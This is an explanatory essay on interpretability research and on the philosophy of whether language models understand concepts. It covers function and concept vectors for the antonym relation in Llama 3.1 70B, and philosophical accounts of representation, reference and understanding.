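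Every attention head got a causal score from patching and an RSA score. The 1,050 prompts make 550,725 pairs. About 14% of these share a relation, so by the same reasoning as in the small example, the highest possible RSA score is about 0.60. Adding up the outputs of the heads with the best causal scores gave a function vector, and adding up those of the heads with the best RSA scores gave what the paper calls a concept vector.

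| Model | Heads in both top 5 lists | Heads in both top 100 lists | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 28 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | about 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 39 | about 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 13 | about 2 |

These models have between 784 and 5,120 heads, so two unrelated rankings would also usually have no heads in common in their top fives. The zeros therefore suggest only that a head's importance for the answer is a poor guide to its RSA score, not that causal heads are especially unlikely to carry abstract information. Further down the lists, the overlap is at least about three times what chance would give, so the two properties aren't entirely independent. But most heads have a causal score close to zero, so a place in the top 100 may not mean much.

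The two kinds of vector also grouped the prompts differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they came from seven different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice ones. This split remained when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer doesn't fully explain it.

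Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, with some remaining similarity within each question type (0.55). Some grouping by relation was bound to appear, because the researchers chose the heads that grouped these same prompts by relation. Steering is a more independent test.

### Steering with "salty"

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each contained three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two examples of English-to-French translation, and then a new word. The models tended to translate the new word into French. The researchers added a vector for the first relation and measured how the next-token probabilities changed.

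When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the start of *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens that gained most from an antonym vector, in percentage points.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

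"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded both the relation and the language. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the format, because those prompts put an opening bracket before each answer's letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

Concept vectors do better in this example than in the overall results. Across relations, function vectors had clearly larger effects when they came from the same format as the ambiguous prompt, but often lost much of that effect when they came from a different format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. The researchers had also used antonym prompts to choose how strongly to add the vectors and how many heads to include, so both kinds of vector may work better on antonyms than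 on other relations.

Further experiments with Spanish support the idea that concept vectors are less tied to a language than function vectors are. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more likely, almost as much as those from French prompts did. They seem to have carried a general signal for "foreign language". The researchers also wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translation into English. On these prompts, concept vectors from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). So the vectors strengthened the antonym relation, while the prompt still determined the language of the answer.

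But concept vectors had hardly any effect on prompts without examples, where function vectors work well. Concept vectors could only strengthen a relation already present in the prompt.

### From "used" to "abstract"

These results show why a vector that makes a model produce opposites in many contexts need not represent the concept of an opposite. Todd and colleagues varied the prompts they inserted a vector into much more than the kind of prompt they extracted it from. A vector for "give the opposite as the next word" would have passed their tests, though it is less abstract than the concept of an antonym. To find out whether a component that a model uses is also abstract, researchers have to extract its activations from prompts in one format and insert them into prompts in another.

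Opiełka and colleagues did this with patching as well as steering. Patching within one format might favour heads specific to that format, so they took activations from intact prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another. They tried all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. In each combination, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads.

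| From | Into | Largest rise in the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 |
| English | French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

The last two rows are weak evidence about any head, because no single head had much effect there. In the row for multiple choice into English, however, a head's output on multiple-choice prompts helped the model answer open-ended ones, even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly at right angles. This would be hard to explain if the vectors had nothing in common.

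One possibility is that the vectors have a small part in common and a large part that depends on the format. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector is the sum of a concept part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, and that all the parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of two vectors for the same concept in different formats is then

1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

which looks like almost no similarity, even though both contain exactly the same concept part. This is the situation of Component B in the small example, which carried some information about the relation and scored 0. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept should be detectable through cosine similarity, but a large format part could drown it out. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations before comparing the vectors would be one way to look for it.

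So the function-vector heads are less abstract than many researchers had assumed, but the results don't rule out that they carry some abstract information. Other components may be abstract and also used by the model. When Dumas and colleagues averaged a noun's activations over several languages and patched them into a new translation prompt, the model translated that noun. However, they patched all of a layer's activations at a position, while Opiełka and colleagues scored single heads, and the model may handle nouns differently from relations.

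### From "abstract" to "used"

By contrast, the concept-vector heads' outputs follow the relation across formats, as a concept representation's should, but patching any one of these heads did not noticeably restore the right answer. Using only RSA, the researchers might have concluded that these heads are how the model solves antonym questions.

Usama and Chang report a similar gap between models, though their evidence for it is weaker than it seems. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found little shared information. Removing the directions that such a probe relies on changed only 1.5–5.5% of predictions.

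Patching one head at a time could also underestimate the effect of the concept-vector heads. If a dozen heads carry the same information, restoring one of them in a corrupted prompt may change little while the other eleven still carry the wrong signal. Opiełka and colleagues mention another limit. They selected heads by an RSA score that is highest for heads that separate all seven relations at once, so they may have missed a head that represents only antonyms. They also didn't study how the two sets of heads develop during training or whether they interact when the model answers.

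They suggest two explanations for the split. The concept-vector heads might detect which relation a prompt is about, while the function-vector heads carry out the task. This would fit the finding that concept vectors strengthen a relation only when it is already in the prompt. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads might be a backup that contributes little as long as the main heads work. The two sets of heads are in similar layers, so they may well operate in parallel.

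Removing whole groups of heads could help distinguish these explanations. If the concept-vector heads supply the function-vector heads with the relation, removing all the concept-vector heads at once should make the model worse at the task. If they are a backup, removing them alone should have little effect, but removing both groups should reduce performance more than removing the function-vector heads alone.

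## What it would take to say a model understands a concept

Llama 3.1 70B can give the opposite of a word, and some of its attention heads respond to the antonym relation in much the same way across different kinds of question. Whether this means it understands what an opposite is depends partly on what understanding requires. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, especially about whether the right behaviour is enough.

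### A machine that answers from a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a giant table. As Yetman describes it, the table lists a reply that Block's aunt Bertha might give to anything a person might say, so the machine talks like her. Many people are reluctant to say that such a machine understands anything. If they are right, behaviour alone can't settle whether a system understands, and its internal organisation matters too.

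Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word conversations, while the largest language models have trillions of weights (around 10¹²). A real model that converses well on new subjects must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations. That still leaves many possibilities, including comparing new sentences with stored ones.

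In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores measurements for certain times, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. LOOK-UP gets 83% of a test right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. The higher score might count in LOOK-UP's favour if understanding consists in what a system can do (an ability-based account). The score is only indirect evidence of understanding if understanding consists in what the system has inside (a model-based account).

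Someone who holds an ability-based account can still justify preferring EQUATION by testing both systems on a new time. If LOOK-UP stores only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. This reply doesn't work against Block's machine, because its table has an entry for every question anyone could ask. Model-based accounts also have a problem, which Chen and colleagues point out: we might not credit people with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if their brains encoded it. An account that requires both the right internal structure and behaviour that depends on it would handle both cases. Researchers can also test whether a model meets this requirement by intervening on the structure.

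### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Structure it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions or appearances of one thing | A feature that responds to all of them | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
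| State-of-the-world | Separate things, through facts that happen to be true | Learned links between features, or an internal state that changes as the world does | "Marie Curie was a physicist"; the discs on an Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that computes the answers | Modular addition |

Block's machine would lack all three. Its entries for "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco" might both give 1937 as the opening year, but nothing in the table would link them.

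Beckmann and Queloz rank principled understanding highest. They argue that the modular addition network meets philosophers' main conditions for it, partly because one procedure covers every sum. The network does less well by a standard that Chen and colleagues attribute to the philosopher James Woodward, which is the ability to say what would happen if things were different. Its weights fix its angles as multiples of 2π/113, so it can't work out 100 + 20 modulo 112. A child who understands clock arithmetic can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one. The network's procedure works for only one modulus, so it falls short of understanding modular addition.

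Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallised, because the network acquired it in training and can't extend it afterwards. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on a new problem. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are better evidence of fluid understanding than the addition network, although the proofs don't reveal the mechanism that produced them.

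A large model also has many mechanisms that work on the same task in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely. Another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely and the alternatives less likely. Some of these mechanisms are general and others are shallow, and the shallow ones can override the general ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe research in which models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as one about apples being institutions. The models had a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content had a stronger effect on the answer.

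The question "does this model understand logic?" may have no single answer if the circuit that follows the rules produces only some of the model's answers. Beckmann and Queloz think this gives us less reason to trust a model than a person with the same score. They acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but people can also notice and override them.

### What makes an internal state a representation

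All three kinds of understanding depend on internal states that represent something, which a successful probe can't establish. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Philosophers have therefore proposed stricter criteria. They disagree about the details, but four conditions recur:

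1. The state carries information about the thing it represents.
2. The system uses that information.
3. This use helps to explain why the system succeeds at a task.
4. The state can be wrong.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, emphasises the third, because a match between internal states and the world is easy to find. For example, words for similar colours produce similar activations in BERT, an older language model. The match could be a coincidence, or the activations might follow patterns in how people use colour words, which happen to mirror the colours themselves. A better case is the rat's brain, where certain cells are each most active in a particular place and the cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections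 to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are right, the match between cells and places explains how the rat gets there.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes the fourth condition because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT can misrepresent the word. The researcher could test the explanation by changing the activations so that they mark "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT accepts the sentence.

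Yetman leaves this condition out, arguing that accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that gets every other road wrong, while a driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. But Harding requires only that a representation could be wrong, and she allows that a wrong one may do no harm. Yetman's examples are compatible with this condition. The highway map, for instance, is a representation with errors that don't cause the driver to fail.

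Something must also determine when an activation counts as an error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) offers one answer. As Beckmann and Queloz report it, training keeps changes that improve the model's output, so it gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects. If a state has the function of indicating bridges, its activation for a tunnel is a mistake, much as a smoke detector gives a false alarm when burnt toast sets it off.

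Othello-GPT's representation of who owns a disc is a good test case, because researchers have studied it in so many ways.

| Condition | Evidence from Othello-GPT | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | A linear probe labels discs as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy | Yes |
| Used by the system | After an edit to one disc, the predicted moves fit the new board, with 0.10 mistakes on average | Yes |
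| Explains success | Edits also work for boards that no legal game can reach, so stored games can't explain the legal moves | Yes, though simpler cues may be enough late in the game |
| Can be wrong | After an edit, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the real game | Yes for edited states |

An experimenter caused the errors in the last row, so they don't show that the network's ordinary mistakes also come from misrepresented discs. To test that, a researcher would have to find an illegal prediction, correct the network's representation of the disc it had wrong, and see whether the prediction became legal.

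The antonym heads in Llama 3.1 70B don't meet the conditions as well. The concept-vector heads meet the first condition but perhaps not the second. The function-vector heads clearly affect the answer, but they may represent something narrower than the relation. None of the four conditions requires invariance, so a state can meet all of them without being a concept representation.

The standard for calling a state a belief is higher still. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require that the representation be accurate and that the model use it. They also require coherence (a model shouldn't count both a statement and its negation as true) and uniformity (it should represent truth in the same way across subjects). The truth probes that worked on several kinds of factual statement but failed on flattery suggest that uniformity will be hard to achieve.

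### Whether text alone can supply meaning

In Othello, the list of moves determines the whole board, so a network can work out everything about the board from text. It is less obvious that a network could learn from text what a coconut is. Williams retells a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the word with one. Bender and Koller argue that a language model trained only on text is in the same position and can learn the form of language but not its meaning.

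One reply, from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), is that if representing something means carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier, because probes find such information in them. But Williams points out that people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past, so an internal state that tracks the word "coconut" is a poor guide to where any coconuts are.

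Text preserves many of the relations between things. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes computers use for colours. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum. The model then had to name colours from another part, and the right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When the researchers shifted all the codes together, so that every pair was new but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the score was 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it fell to 13%. Memorised pairs can't explain the 36% score, so the model must have learned something about how colours relate to one another.

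That doesn't fully answer Williams, who could say the model has learned the structure of colour vocabulary. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether models that learn only from text represent the world. To show that they do, researchers would need a task where success depends on the colours and not only on the words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière instead look at how a model's internal state came about. They argue that some models, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, have the right causal history to refer to things in the world. On this view, if people reward true answers about coconuts, training favours internal states partly because they fit the facts about coconuts. Chen and colleagues mention a similar argument about Napoleon. Nobody alive has met him, but we can refer to him because a chain of speakers connects us to people who did, and a model that learns from those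 speakers' texts may belong to the same chain. By that reasoning, the octopus could refer to coconuts too, since the islanders' dealings with coconuts shaped the messages it learned from. Critics answer that reference also requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that reference amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that this leaves unclear what reference achieves. Reference would at least determine what a model's state is about, which is a different question from how well the model can reason with it.

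Many current models also learn from pictures, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to photographs as well as text. This weakens the comparison with the octopus, although Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The octopus argument is strongest for concepts that depend on the senses, such as the taste of coconut, and much weaker for addition or logical validity, because texts contain actual sums and arguments. This fits the finding by Xu, Peng and colleagues that language models resemble people least on features that involve the senses or movement.

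### Using a concept wherever it applies

Another objection is that someone who understands a concept can use it in any suitable task. By this standard, a model doesn't understand a concept if it defines the concept correctly but then misapplies it, a failure known as potemkin understanding.

However, neither applying a concept correctly nor misapplying it shows conclusively whether a model understands it. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who is driving home by a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she succeeds, she may have a mental map of the area, but she could also have tried every road or followed a rule that happened to work, such as "take every right turn". If she fails, she may still have a map, because roadworks could have blocked the way.

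Linguists make a similar allowance when they blame a speaker's slips on memory or attention rather than ignorance of the grammar. Millière and Buckner think this could apply to language models, but they warn that such excuses need independent evidence, because otherwise no failure would count against a model. Researchers had that evidence in the experiments with absurd premises, because they had found the logical circuit that other mechanisms overrode. Where nobody has found such a mechanism, repeated failure on ordinary uses is good evidence that the model's understanding is narrow. If a mechanism exists but hardly ever affects the output, the model is like the person who encodes Newton's law and keeps misapplying it.

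Another objection is that the question may not be well defined. Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that what a network knows about one verb may not be separable from what it knows about the whole class. If they are right, it may make little sense to ask which of the two kinds of knowledge a model has.

But there can be clear cases of memorisation and generalisation even if the line between them is blurred. Yetman cites 2023 work by Henighan and colleagues, who argue that networks represent individual training examples when they overfit and general features when they generalise, using overlapping directions in both cases. Merullo and colleagues removed most of the memorised wrong labels from an image classifier while improving its accuracy on new photographs, so memorised and general knowledge were at least partly separable there. The answer may well be different for verbs. A researcher could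 change what a model has learned about "give" and measure how much its use of "sell" changes too. A large effect would show that the model uses many of the same internal mechanisms for both verbs, but not whether the shared part is a rule or just an overlap between similar words.

### States that match no human concept

A model could also have internal states that affect its behaviour but match no human concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues named these xeno-representations in *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026), and distinguished identifying a state from interpreting it. A researcher might be able to locate a direction in a model's activations, predict when it will be active and change the output by adding it, but still not know what it stands for.

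Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on a counting argument. Ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) ways to divide those states into two groups. In an idealised network with infinitely many states, there are more such divisions than finite descriptions, so some divisions have no finite description. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. Another problem is that anything a real network computes has a finite description, namely its code and weights. The counting argument can't show whether a person could make sense of that description.

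Their point about research methods is more convincing. Probes can only find concepts researchers already have, and even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge its results by whether they can name what it found. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that models have no others. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for states that researchers can find repeatedly and that have consistent effects, but whose labels remain vague or keep changing.

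If a state has no good label, it may be that nobody has described it well yet, as with the Othello board before researchers tried "mine" and "yours". Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" is a human concept now but was not one a century ago. By this definition, a network's concept becomes a human one as soon as people learn to use it. He thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and mentions evidence that image classifiers make predictions using textures that people don't use.

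The four conditions for representation are hard to apply to a nameless state. Researchers can show that the network uses the state, and that removing it makes performance worse, without knowing what it means. But until they have some idea of what it is supposed to track, they can't say what it carries information about or when it is wrong, so they can't establish that it represents anything.

### How to word a claim

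Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who says a system understands something should specify the system, the thing it understands and the account of understanding, then check that the evidence fits all three. The system needs care because a model with a search engine, or with a person guiding it step by step, may manage things that the model alone cannot. "Language models understand opposites" specifies almost nothing. The experiments by Opiełka and colleagues support a claim with these details:

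| Detail | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| Concept | The antonym relation between single words, as distinct from six other relations |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B on its own |
| Inputs | Open-ended questions in English and French, and multiple-choice questions |
| Test | RSA on the outputs of attention heads, followed by patching one head at a time |

The claim would then be that some attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B group antonym prompts together across these formats, but patching any one of them does not noticeably restore the right answer. On a model-based account, this is some evidence that the model understands the relation, and the evidence would be stronger if patching the heads as a group changed the answers. On an ability-based account, it is at most indirect evidence, because researchers would need to test whether the model can use the relation, for example by asking it whether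 two witnesses disagree when one says the soup was hot and the other says it was cold.
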